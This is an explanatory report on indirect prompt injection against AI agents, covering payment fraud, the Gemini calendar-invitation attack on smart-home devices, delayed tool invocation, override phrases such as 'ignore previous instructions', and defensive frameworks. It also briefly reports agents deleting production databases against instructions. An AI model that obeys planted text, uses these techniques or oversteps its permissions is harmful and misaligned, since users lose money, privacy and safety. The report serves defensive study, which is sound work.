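# Planted Instructions That Make AI Agents Spend Money, Send Messages and Operate Devices

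## How planted text becomes an action

An AI agent is a language model connected to software tools that can search a mailbox, pay an invoice, edit a calendar or switch on a heater. The user states a goal, and the model chooses the steps toward it. Along the way it reads a lot of text written by strangers, such as emails, web pages and shared documents. A stranger can put instructions for the agent in that text, and the agent may carry them out using the user's money and accounts. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. It matters more as developers move from chatbots that could only talk to agents with increasingly wide permissions.

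### Agents and tool calls

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for instance by running a function the model has selected) and feeds the result into the next prompt. The model itself only produces text, some of which is formatted as a request that other software can execute.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* sets out the cycle in five steps. The application sends the model the user's message together with a list of available tools. The model replies with one or more tool requests. The application runs them. It then sends the whole conversation back to the model with the results added, and the cycle repeats until the model stops asking for tools. Each request is a tool call, and according to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* it carries an identifier, the name of a tool and an input. A call that pays a bill might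 look like this:

```
{
  "id": "call_0173",
  "name": "send_payment",
  "input": { "payee": "Northgate Timber", "amount": 480, "currency": "EUR" }
}
```

These fields don't record why the model produced the call. The object looks the same whether the request for the payment came from the user or from a sentence in somebody's email.

### One stream of text

An agent's model receives all its input as a single sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Developers divide this sequence with role markers, which label the operator's standing instructions, the user's messages and the results of tools. They also train models to rank these roles, so that a model should use a tool result as information but never follow instructions in it.

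The model learns the ranking in training, and nothing in its design enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why by comparing prompt injection with an older attack. Programs use the language SQL to query databases, and for years attackers could type SQL commands into a web form and have the database run them. Programmers fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents separately, so that the database never interprets the contents as a command. David C points out that a language model has no such separation to enforce, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

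In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied what decides which text a model treats as an order. They trained classifiers on the internal activations of four open-weight models, using passages that were identical except for their role markers, so that the classifiers could learn only the markers' effect. They then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. The classifiers still assigned the messages a 76 to 88% probability of being user text and no more than 20% of being tool output, so how the text sounded affected the result more than its label did.

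That reading also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which an agent summarized a web page containing a planted command to upload a secret file. The agent uploaded the file in 2% of trials where the command registered least as user text, and in 70% of trials where it registered most. The models they probed had between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and it is still unknown whether the largest commercial models represent roles in the same way.

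An instruction's position also affects whether a model follows it. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open-weight models harmless instructions that contradicted one another and varied only how each one arrived. When two conflicting instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95% of the replies that followed either. When the instructions came in separate messages, that share was only 23 to 63%. When an operator's policy at the start conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen models usually followed the later ones in every configuration, while OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. In one trial, instructions from five sources each required a different spelling style for the same data fields, and Qwen3-8B adopted the style it had found in a tool result.

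The instructions clashed over ordinary choices, such as which tool to call first, where to write a file or how to format the output. None of them was an attack, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a thief would succeed. They do show that an operator cannot rely on a model to follow a policy just because it comes from the operator. Laddha and colleagues also searched the replies for keywords suggesting that the model had noticed a conflict. By that count, at most 2.92% of replies flagged the conflict or hedged, so a user would get little warning.

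### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In the direct form, as NIST defines it, the attacker is the system's own user, who types instructions meant to override the operator's, for example to make a shop's chatbot reveal its confidential instructions. In the indirect form, the attacker is a third party who doesn't use the system directly but alters something it will read, and the person harmed is often the user.

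Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that web page text invisible to visitors could steer the Bing chatbot in the browser's sidebar when it read the page. They also foresaw that an assistant able to read and send email could pass a planted message on to other people.

Early planted instructions were blunt commands. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces a later example, an email that outside researchers used against ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like a colleague's note about a company restructuring, with a list of tasks and a claim that the reader's assistant is fully authorized to fetch employee data and submit it to a "compliance" system. In testing, it worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's emails.

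That 50% is an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attack produced the result the researchers counted as success. Researchers can define success in many ways. Ye and colleagues counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file, and ordinary planted commands succeeded in 0 to 2% of trials on five of six models and 26% on the sixth. OpenAI's figure is for one email and one user request. A success rate therefore applies to a particular model, task, wording and criterion, and a low one may mean only that nobody has yet tried the wording that works.

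### The confused deputy

The underlying pattern is older than language models. In 1988, Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a compiler on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so its operators had given it permission to write there. Users could also name a file to receive their debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler used its permission to overwrite the billing records.

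Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the system that housed it, which the compiler could not keep apart. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that someone else induces to use its legitimate permissions on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorizes writing to it. A user could then direct the compiler to the billing file only if they already held a capability for it.

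An agent with a payment tool is in the same position as Hardy's compiler, because it pays with the user's authority but may take the payee's name from a stranger's email. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy", because engineers can repair the compiler but there is no known fix for the model's confusion. He concludes that designers should reduce the risk and limit the damage, and that some systems should not use a language model because they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI is more hopeful about the models and expects a maximally intelligent one to resist manipulation better than a human employee would. But it adds that this will not always be feasible or affordable, and its practical advice is similar to David C's.

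### Five links

A planted instruction has to get through five links before it does harm.

1. The agent reads the planted text.
2. The model follows it, which means that it produces a tool call the user never asked for.
3. A permission covers the action, so that the call will work if it runs.
4. The gate lets it pass. A gate is any check between the agent's decision and the action, such as a spending cap or a request for the user's approval. Some agents have none.
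5. The action takes effect: the money leaves, the message arrives, the door unlocks.

OpenAI describes the first and third links with two terms from software security. The attacker needs a *source*, a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context.

An invented case shows where planted text can fail to become an action. Marta runs a furniture workshop. Her AI assistant reads her mail and pays bills from the business account, and she has set it to ask her before any payment above €500. A thief breaks into a timber supplier's mailbox and emails her from it. The thief puts an instruction between two ordinary paragraphs about delivery dates, telling the assistant to pay an overdue balance of €480 to a new account. Marta asks the assistant to summarize the morning's mail.

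**The agent reads the text.** The assistant calls its mail tool, which returns the full email, and the planted passage becomes part of the conversation. A filter might have removed the passage first, although Marta's email looks like any other payment reminder. Filters do well against crude wording, which is common. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, the security company Forcepoint found stock phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" among the usual triggers on live web pages. OpenAI reports that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks, because spotting one is as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

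**The model follows it.** The model produces either a summary or a payment call. Training makes the summary more likely, and OpenAI says most of the attacks it sees against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Developers can further reduce the chance of a payment call by marking outside content as data. In Marta's case neither measure is enough, and the model writes a call to pay the thief's account.

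**A permission covers the action.** The payment software checks whether the assistant may pay from this account, and it may, because Marta gave it that right for her own invoices. Designers have firmer control here than at the second link, since ordinary software makes the decision and clever wording cannot change the result. David C cites a rule that came out of an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A supplier cannot pay himself out of Marta's account, so an assistant that has just read his email could not do it either. But the rule would also stop the assistant from reading an invoice and paying it in one go, which is what Marta bought it for.

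**The gate lets the payment through** because €480 is below the €500 limit. If Marta had also required approval for every new payee, the assistant would have stopped and shown her the account, and the result would have depended on how carefully she checked it.

**The action takes effect.** The bank sends the money, and the summary on Marta's screen may not mention the payment. The attack can still fail if the bank holds first payments to new payees for a day or if Marta checks the account in time to recall the transfer. David C recommends logging tool calls, including failed ones, because attackers will probably need several tries to refine an attack and the failures may expose them.

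### A simple model of the loss

Marta's thief would not stop at one workshop, since sending the same email to thousands of firms costs him almost nothing. A rough formula shows what he could expect to take:

**expected loss = agents that read the text × probability of obeying × probability of passing the gate × loss per action**

The first factor is the number of agents that take in the planted text and have permission to perform the action, which excludes assistants that can only summarize. The probability of obeying is the chance that the model produces the unwanted tool call, and an attack success rate measured without any gate is an estimate of it. The probability of passing the gate is the chance that the call then goes through, which is 1 where no gate exists. The loss per action is the average damage after any recovery.

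Suppose 10,000 such agents read the email, 2% obey, the gate passes half of the resulting calls and each payment costs €480. The expected loss is €48,000. If the thief finds wording that half of the agents obey and nothing else changes, the expected loss rises to €1.2 million.

The model is illustrative, and in at least one respect it makes the defender look safer than they are, because it treats the factors as independent. A thief who suspects a €500 threshold may ask for €480, taking less per action for a better chance of getting past the gate. The formula also gives only an average. Thousands of agents may run on the same AI model and fail on the same sentence, so the real total could be close to nothing or many times the expected figure.

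The nearest published counterpart is *Invitation Is All You Need!*, in which Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) hijacked Google's Gemini assistants through emails, calendar invitations and shared files. They graded each attack by combining impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four scores, for money, daily operations, safety and privacy. On the money scale, a loss under $100 is minor and one above $10,000 is critical. Likelihood is the average of six factors, including the attacker's equipment, expertise and preparation time. None of the six measures how often the assistant obeys the planted text, so the score shows how easy an attack is to attempt but not how often it works.

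### Whether anyone can undo it

The last factor in the formula depends heavily on how easily the action can be undone. Nassi and colleagues rate a deleted calendar entry as a minor operational harm because the user can easily restore it. Restoring it only helps if she notices the deletion before the meeting starts.

A fraudulent card payment is harder to undo, but the cardholder can dispute the charge and the card issuer can reverse it. This takes time and may only move the loss to a merchant. No bank can reverse a cryptocurrency transfer once the network has confirmed it, so the owner depends on the recipient choosing to return the money or on an exchange freezing the funds in time. Two payments of the same size can therefore have very different losses in the formula.

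Anyone at home can quickly close the opened window, so Nassi and colleagues score the operational harm as minor. But they score the safety harm as severe, because a burglar may have climbed in, and the privacy harm as critical, because someone may have photographed the resident. Closing the window undoes neither harm. They also note that a person who is away may take hours or days to discover that the boiler is running. A log and an undo button may be enough protection for a calendar entry, but for a cryptocurrency transfer or an open window, the protection has to work before the fifth link.

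## From leaked data to unauthorized actions

Early research on planted text mostly showed assistants giving away secrets, and most published exploits still end in stolen data. Very few cases come with a confirmed loss. Planted text can also make agents take actions, and a common view now is that this is the greater danger. That view fits what agents are able to do much better than it fits the attacks so far.

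### Confidentiality and integrity

In information security, a loss of confidentiality means that someone reads information without permission, while a loss of integrity means that someone changes something without permission, for example by sending a payment, deleting a file or unlocking a door.

A model's weakness to planted instructions can lead to both leaked data and unauthorized actions. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a guide for developers, describes a hypothetical Email-Bot that reads its owner's inbox and sends replies. A spam email with planted text could make the bot forward private messages to the attacker or send phishing messages to the owner's friends. If the bot could only summarize mail for its owner, it could do neither.

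One attack can also do both kinds of damage. Simon Willison, the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", gives an example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). An attacker's email asks the assistant to forward any password-reset messages and then delete them from the inbox. Forwarding the messages leaks data, and deleting them is an unauthorized change. The attacker can then use the reset links to log in as the owner without using the agent again.

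A test at the Dutch bank Bunq shows that the harm planted text can do depends on the assistant's permissions. Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe the test in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Their security company, Blue41, sent a customer account €0.02 with planted text in the payment description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant for recent transactions, the assistant read the description and delivered a personalized phishing message inside the bank's own app. The attacker would profit only if the customer fell for the message. Against an assistant that could make transfers, the same attack might have moved money directly.

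Data leaks and unauthorized actions also need different fixes. Willison writes that vendors promptly fixed almost all the leaks he had collected, usually by closing the channel through which the data left. These fixes left the model as easy to mislead as before. The same approach does little for an agent that pays bills, because closing the payment channel would stop it from paying them.

### How agents gained their permissions

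By May 2023, Willison's list of products in which researchers had found data-stealing injections included ChatGPT's plugins, which let the chatbot call other companies' services. During 2024 he added workplace assistants that mainly found and summarized information, such as Amazon Q, GitHub Copilot Chat and Slack's assistant. In February 2025 he added Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites on a person's behalf.

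Agents quickly gained more permissions after that. By June 2025 researchers had attacked Microsoft 365 Copilot, which can read a company's email and documents. In July OpenAI added a browser automation feature to ChatGPT called ChatGPT agent. That year Nassi and colleagues used calendar invitations to make Gemini open windows and switch on a boiler.

OpenAI released its Atlas browser in October 2025 with what Willison describes as an experimental agent mode, which can navigate pages and interact with them for the user. A developer can list the permissions of an agent with a fixed set of tools, but an agent in a logged-in browser can potentially do whatever the user's open accounts allow. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, acknowledged this difference at launch in a post that Willison (2025) quotes in his blog series *Prompt injection*. Stuckey recommended logged-in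 mode for narrow tasks on very trusted sites, and logged-out mode for work that doesn't need the user's accounts.

Agents can now spend money too. Amazon customers can let Alexa for Shopping buy things for them (Kiplinger, *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*), and some trading agents can place orders through brokerage accounts. In September 2026, six large banks warned that shopping agents could create new fraud, privacy and payment risks (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Six Banks Warn AI Shopping Agents Could Create New Fraud Risks*).

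A month later, Bonk (2026) reported in *Unauthorized AI agents are reportedly already accessing US bank accounts* that sources at several banks had seen agents act independently of their users' instructions. These reports are weak evidence of injection, because agents can also depart from their instructions by mistake.

### The lethal trifecta and the Agents Rule of Two

In June 2025 Willison published a test for data theft risk. An agent is vulnerable if it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which he called the lethal trifecta. In October Meta published its Agents Rule of Two, modelled partly on his test. Under Meta's rule, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within a session. If a task needs all three, a person or some other reliable check has to supervise it.

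| | Lethal trifecta | Agents Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | Untrusted content | Untrustworthy inputs |
| What it can reach | Private data | Sensitive systems or private data |
| What it can do | Communicate externally in a way that could steal data | Change state or communicate externally |

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file, a bank balance or a thermostat. An assistant that reads calendar invitations and runs a boiler but cannot send anything out of the house is safe by Willison's test, because no stolen data can leave. But it has all three properties in Meta's rule, because the boiler is a sensitive system and switching it on changes its state.

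By adding those words, Meta conceded that an agent can do serious harm even when it cannot leak data. Willison agreed in his November post, writing that the trifecta's one problem was that it covered only data theft, and that agents with tools faced other, "even nastier" risks.

Meta also conceded that developers cannot yet rely on detecting planted text, and it offers the rule as an interim measure. A study Willison discusses in the same post supports that caution. Fourteen researchers, some of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, adapting their attacks to each one. They broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations.

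Meta also drew on a rule that the developers of Google's Chromium browser adopted in 2019. According to Willison (2025), in *Chromium Docs*, their code may combine at most two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. A browser engineer can therefore keep the inputs and the privilege by writing in a safer language. Agent developers don't have that option, because Meta regards prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models, so they have to give up some input, access or freedom to act.

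Meta works through the choices for Email-Bot:

- It reads mail only from trusted senders.
- It has no access to sensitive data or systems.
- It sends messages only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft.

Marta's bill-paying assistant, from the earlier example, shows the limits of each choice. A list of trusted senders would have let the thief through, because he wrote from her supplier's real mailbox. Without access to the business account, the assistant couldn't have paid bills. The remaining choice was approval, which Marta required only above €500, so the assistant had all three properties and no supervision when it paid €480.

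Meta's original diagram of the new rule labelled every pair of properties "safe". Willison objected that one pair, untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state, could still cause harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that the second property covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it could act only where a mistake would not seriously affect its user's security, such as in a sandbox isolated from real systems. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk".

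Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it leaves the developer to decide which systems are sensitive. It also defines harm from the user's point of view. One of Meta's examples is a research assistant that fills in forms on arbitrary websites from a browser with none of the user's logins. A stranger who hijacked it might do the user little harm but still flood other people's sites with junk. Meta lists spam among the threats the rule doesn't address, along with misinformation in an agent's answers. An assistant that could only read transactions and reply to its customer would satisfy the rule, but it could still deliver the kind of phishing message Blue41 produced at Bunq.

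### What Google found on the public web

In April 2026 Google published a study of instructions planted on real web pages, rather than in demonstrations. Its researchers searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of 2 to 3 billion pages, mostly static ones such as blogs and forums.

They first looked for familiar wording, such as orders to ignore instructions or sentences addressed to an AI. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the page around it. Finally, people reviewed the results. All three steps were necessary because most initial matches were harmless, often appearing in research papers and articles about prompt injection.

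Much of the rest was not an attack on anybody. Some authors hid jokes that told an assistant to change its tone, and others asked AI tools to add useful context to their summaries. Businesses tried to make assistants recommend them over competitors, in one case with text that seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. A few site owners tried to keep AI systems away, and one lured them to a page that never finishes loading.

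A small number of the malicious pages tried to steal data, and the example Google describes is a site owner's experiment. The others were destructive, with commands to delete every file on the user's machine. Google thought the file-deletion attack was unlikely to succeed. It saw no significant use of the advanced data-theft techniques that researchers had published in 2025. Google does not list planted payment orders as a category, although Forcepoint has found some on live pages.

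Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. It gave no absolute numbers, so the increase could be a handful of pages or many thousands. Three months is also a short period for projecting a trend.

Google found low sophistication partly because it searched for stock phrases, which mostly turns up attackers who use them. The search might well have missed the email about a company restructuring that fooled ChatGPT, for example. Google acknowledges that its approach could miss uncommon wording and that the archive leaves out most social media. The archive also doesn't cover private mail or calendar invitations, where an assistant like Marta's does much of its reading.

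Google nevertheless expects more and better attacks. It reasons that attackers weigh effort against reward, and until recently a hijacked AI system often couldn't carry out a malicious action reliably. More capable agents are more valuable targets, and attackers can use their own agents to reduce the effort an attack takes. This forecast is based on incentives, and the pages Google found do not yet support it.

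### Most disclosed exploits still leak data

Willison's list of June 2025 names 17 products or features in which planted text could steal data. He was collecting only cases of data theft, so the list doesn't show how common other attacks were. The collection has kept growing, from 21 blog posts tagged "lethal-trifecta" in January 2026 to 30 by September, although some of those discuss new products and not attacks.

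Later disclosures follow the same pattern, even when the agent could do far more than read. One of the posts under that tag describes how the security company PromptArmor attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool, by hiding text in a tiny font on a web page that posed as a technical guide. Gemini, the model inside the tool, gathered passwords and code from the user's workspace and sent them through a browser to the attacker's site. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) reports that another company, Capsule Security, found that year that attackers could extract corporate data from Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce through public forms. Both vendors issued patches.

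Leaks probably dominate partly because they require little permission. Willison points out that an agent can pass on stolen information by loading an image or showing a link for the user to click, whereas it needs a payment tool to steal money. Researchers can also prove a leak with dummy data, without moving anyone's money. The pattern therefore reflects what is easy to demonstrate more than what criminals would prefer. A leak of passwords, as in the Antigravity attack, may also lead to unauthorized actions that no one traces back to the planted text.

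Agents have seriously damaged data without any attacker. The security company Curity lists an agent from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite explicit instructions not to change code. Another agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, deleted the database of the car-rental software provider PocketOS and caused a 30-hour outage. The prompt injections on Curity's list, at GitHub and Salesforce, were vulnerabilities that researchers found. The deleted databases are good evidence that agents have dangerous permissions, but they do not show that attackers have learned to exploit those permissions.

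Confirmed losses from planted instructions are rare. In one case, an attacker emptied a Grok-linked cryptocurrency wallet of tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000, according to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

### What incident counts cannot show

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, tried to compare practitioners' opinions with recorded incidents in its 2026 list for language-model applications. According to ReversingLabs, the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year in a row. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, prompt injection would not have made the top ten on incident numbers alone.

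OWASP attributes the low count to security teams working hard to stop injection, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database. This is plausible, but the count would also be low if the risk were small.

The rankings only partly support a shift from disclosure to action. Excessive agency, which covers damaging actions by systems with too many functions or permissions, or too much autonomy, rose from sixth place to third. Disclosure of sensitive information stayed second, and practitioners' view of it closely matched the incident record. Excessive agency also includes damage from ambiguous or unexpected model outputs, so its higher ranking doesn't necessarily mean that attacks increased.

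Another OWASP report, a 2026 review of agent security, points the other way. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the review cites catalogued software flaws, vendor advisories and breach reports, where the previous edition listed plausible threats. The two OWASP publications differ in scope, since one covers language-model applications generally and the other covers agents. A catalogued flaw is also just a weakness that someone found, and it may never have caused any harm.

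Incident lists also mix very different events. OWASP (2025) says its round-up includes both documented exploits and vulnerability research. A leading case in a later edition was the theft of about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government agencies, according to SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*. The attackers used Claude and ChatGPT as their own tools, and no planted text had hijacked anyone's agent.

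The OECD's incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, classed Capsule Security's findings as a realized harm, although the summary describes flaws that researchers discovered and names no victim. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) surveys the entries that the AI Incident Database added between February and April 2026, so a high count for the quarter may reflect editors catching up on older events.

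None of these sources counts how many agents read planted text and ignored it, so they cannot give a rate. They may also miss successful thefts. Aaron Painter, chief executive of the company Nametag, told Kiplinger that banks regard a purchase as the customer's responsibility once the customer has authorized an AI to act. If Marta's bank took that view, its records would show an ordinary €480 payment. Nobody would report a prompt injection unless someone checked the supplier's email and found the extra instruction between the delivery dates.

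## Calendar invitations that operated a smart home

In 2025 three security researchers operated the lights, boiler and window shutters of a flat in Tel Aviv by sending calendar invitations. They put instructions in the invitations' titles, and Gemini, Google's AI assistant, carried them out after someone asked it about the week's events. The researchers wrote the planted text themselves and filmed the results, so the cause is certain, unlike in many cases in the incident lists.

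Nassi and colleagues describe the attack in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, the study that rated the impact of the opened window and the deleted calendar entry. They attacked only their own accounts. According to WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025), they believe theirs was the first attack on a generative AI system to have effects in the physical world. Google told the magazine that no malicious hackers had used the flaws.

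### One orchestrator and many agents

At the time, people could use Gemini through a web app, a mobile app or Google Assistant. In all three, an orchestrator model converses with the user, turns each request into a series of tasks and gives each task to a specialized agent with its own tools. The Calendar Agent can list, add, change and delete events. The Home Agent, which works through the mobile app, controls lights, thermostats and other appliances. On Android phones, a Utilities Agent can open other apps.

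The home controls were fairly new. Willison (2024) quotes Google's help text from November 2024, which described them as a convenience and said they could not perform some actions on locks, doors, gates and cameras. They could control lights, heating and window coverings. Nassi and colleagues write about opening the flat's "windows", but WIRED describes smart shutters rolling up, which fits Google's list better.

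Only the orchestrator could start an agent, so the Calendar Agent could not start the Home Agent. Each agent also worked in a private context and returned only its output to the orchestrator. These two rules should have confined a hijacked Calendar Agent to the calendar. But its output could still carry planted text to the orchestrator, because users who ask about their calendar want to see event titles.

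### From the invitation to the boiler

The attack on the boiler went as follows:

1. The attacker sends the victim a Google Calendar invitation with instructions in its title.
2. The victim asks Gemini about upcoming events.
3. The orchestrator starts the Calendar Agent, which fetches the events and returns them, including the planted title.
4. The title is now in the orchestrator's context, next to the user's own messages. Gemini answers the question, and nothing happens to the boiler yet.
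5. The victim types "thanks". The orchestrator starts the Home Agent, which turns the boiler on.

The planted title contained an imitation of the markers that end a list of events, a claim that the user had given Gemini a new role, and an instruction to wait for an everyday reply before using the Home Agent. The researchers wrote everything in English and needed no access to the model's internals. The attack fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that a model is more likely to obey text it identifies as the user's, although they tested open-weight models, not Gemini.

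Almost any English reply from the victim would trigger the attack that deleted a calendar event. In another version, WIRED reports, Gemini asked whether it could do anything else, and replying "no" made it open Zoom and start a video call. Nassi and colleagues call this a "1/2-click" attack because it needs some action from the victim, but only one that people perform several times a day.

Getting the invitation into the calendar may be harder than it seems. Google Calendar lets users add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after responding by email. Andy Wen, a security director at Google, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default setting. The researchers answered that some of the 14 attacks also worked through an email subject or a document title. They demonstrated the theft of email and the Zoom call through email, but the paper's attacks on home devices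 all use calendar titles.

The paper argues that most people probably keep the default setting, and that Google discourages the stricter one by warning that it may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts. It also points out that the attacker may be someone the victim knows, such as a spouse, a boss or a former friend. Their invitations would often arrive under the stricter setting too. The dispute leaves it unclear how likely a complete stranger would be to succeed.

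### Why a delay defeated the rules

The rule on starting agents controlled who could start one, but not whose text had prompted the decision. The Calendar Agent passed the planted title to the orchestrator, which was allowed to start the Home Agent and did so. This is another case of Hardy's confused deputy, with the orchestrator in the role of the compiler.

The delay got around another protection, which Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, had discovered in November 2023. He describes it in *Google Gemini*, on his blog Embrace The Red. While testing Google's chatbot, then called Bard, he found that planted text could make it use several connected tools at once, including those for flights and hotels. It would not use the Workspace tool, which gave access to the user's email and documents. He concluded that Google blocked this tool during any turn (one user message and the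 reply to it) in which untrusted content entered the conversation.

Rehberger therefore wrote a test email that told the chatbot to wait for the user's next request, then search the user's files for a document about cats and print it word for word. The user asked for a summary of the email, then asked another question, and the chatbot fetched the document.

A check that covers only the new material in each turn misses this attack. In the first turn, that material comes from a stranger, so the check blocks sensitive tools. In the second turn, the only new material is the user's message, so the check allows them, although the stranger's instruction is still in the context. The instruction was to act when the user said a certain word, and the user has now said it, so from the conversation alone the tool call looks like something the user requested.

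At the time, Rehberger thought the impact was limited because Google had closed a channel for leaking data and the tools could mostly only read. He warned that the impact would be high if Google added tools that could write or post content. Google added home controls about a year after his first report.

He showed the technique again in February 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. An uploaded document made Gemini save false facts about its user to long-term memory once the user replied "yes", "sure" or "no". Google rated the problem's likelihood and impact as low.

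Nassi and colleagues sent Google their own findings the same month, about 15 months after Rehberger first reported delayed invocation. Their contribution was to apply the technique widely, especially to devices.

Rehberger proposes that once untrusted content has entered a conversation, the user should have to confirm every sensitive tool call, however many turns later it comes. This would prevent the delayed trigger from causing such a call without the user's approval. But someone who checks the calendar in the morning and uses the same chat to turn on the lights in the evening would have to confirm the lights command too, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

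### Fourteen scenarios in five classes

Nassi and colleagues present 14 scenarios in five classes, with these ratings:

| Class | Scenario | Worst impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | Abusive speech | Moderate | High |
| | Spam | Minor | Medium |
| | Phishing | Critical | Very high |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Disinformation | Negligible | Low |
| Tool misuse | Deleting or adding calendar events | Minor | Medium |
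| Automatic agent invocation | Opening windows | Critical | Critical |
| | Turning on a boiler | Moderate | High |
| | Switching lights | Moderate | High |
| Automatic app invocation | Downloading a file | Minor | Medium |
| | Locating the user | Moderate | High |
| | Streaming the user's video | Critical | Critical |
| | Stealing meeting details | Severe | Very high |
| | Stealing email | Critical | Critical |
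| | A worm that spreads by email | Critical | Critical |

Short-term context poisoning affects a single conversation, and every other class of attack begins with it. In one demonstration, Google Assistant read out a false diagnosis and a wish that the user would die. In another, Gemini recommended investing in a particular Kickstarter project after the user thanked it. Long-term memory poisoning writes to the memory that Gemini carries into later conversations, as in Rehberger's second test.

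The difference between tool misuse and automatic agent invocation matters most when judging an agent's permissions. In tool misuse, the planted text reaches Gemini through the Calendar Agent and makes it use that agent's tools, for example to delete an event. The damage is limited to what the Calendar Agent is permitted to do, so a user can see the worst case by reviewing its permissions. In automatic agent invocation, the text enters through the Calendar Agent but the Home Agent acts. The worst case depends on every agent the orchestrator can start, so even a calendar reader with no access to devices can be used to operate them. Attackers can use company agents in the same way to reach colleagues' more powerful agents.

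Automatic app invocation extends this to other apps on the phone. The Utilities Agent opened Zoom, which already had camera permission, and Zoom sent the victim's video to a meeting the attacker controlled. The agent also opened the attacker's website in the browser. The site recorded the phone's IP address, which gives its rough location. This class of attack works only on Android because it relies on Android's permissions for launching apps.

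The paper claims to demonstrate all 14 scenarios, but it supports three of them only by argument. For phishing, it argues that a link to a fake login page would work the same way as the Kickstarter link. For disinformation, it cites Rehberger's memory attack. The worm is an extrapolation from the email theft, with the same planted text sent to stolen contacts. The other 11 have demonstrations, though some are modest. The stolen "email" was the subject line of one message, and the stolen meeting details were six titles.

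### How the scoring works

The authors adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a standard for assessing cyber risks in cars. Each of the six likelihood factors has a score from 0 to 3, and a higher score means an easier attack:

- **Equipment, 3:** an ordinary laptop or phone is enough.
- **Expertise, 2:** the attacker needs roughly the skills of a computing graduate.
- **Window of opportunity, 3:** the attack can happen at any time.
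- **Knowledge, 2:** the attacker must know the victim's email address.
- **Preparation time, 3:** less than a day.
- **User interaction, 2:** the victim must do something routine, such as ask about upcoming events.

The average is (3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5, and 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". Thirteen scenarios get this score. Phishing requires much more from the victim, who has to enter their details, so its last factor is 0 and its average is 2.17, which counts as "likely".

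Three of the scenarios show how much it matters that impact is the worst of the four scores:

| | Financial | Operational | Safety | Privacy | Worst | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows | Negligible | Minor | Severe | Critical | Critical | Critical |
| Boiler | Minor | Minor | Moderate | Negligible | Moderate | High |
| Deleted event | Negligible | Minor | Negligible | Negligible | Minor | Medium |

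A grid then combines the two results. A "very likely" attack is rated medium risk if its impact is minor, high if moderate, very high if severe, and critical if critical.

### What the 73% figure means

The paper's headline result is that 73% of the threats pose a "High-Critical" risk, meaning high, very high or critical. However, 10 of the 14 scenarios it lists fall in that range, which is 71%. The 73% could come from counting the Zoom attack twice, which would give 11 of 15. The paper's summary table lists that attack under two delivery routes, and a talk abstract by Nassi and colleagues counts 15 exploits. The figure could also come from counting only the 11 scenarios with demonstrations, eight of which are in the range. The paper doesn't explain the difference, which is too small to matter much.

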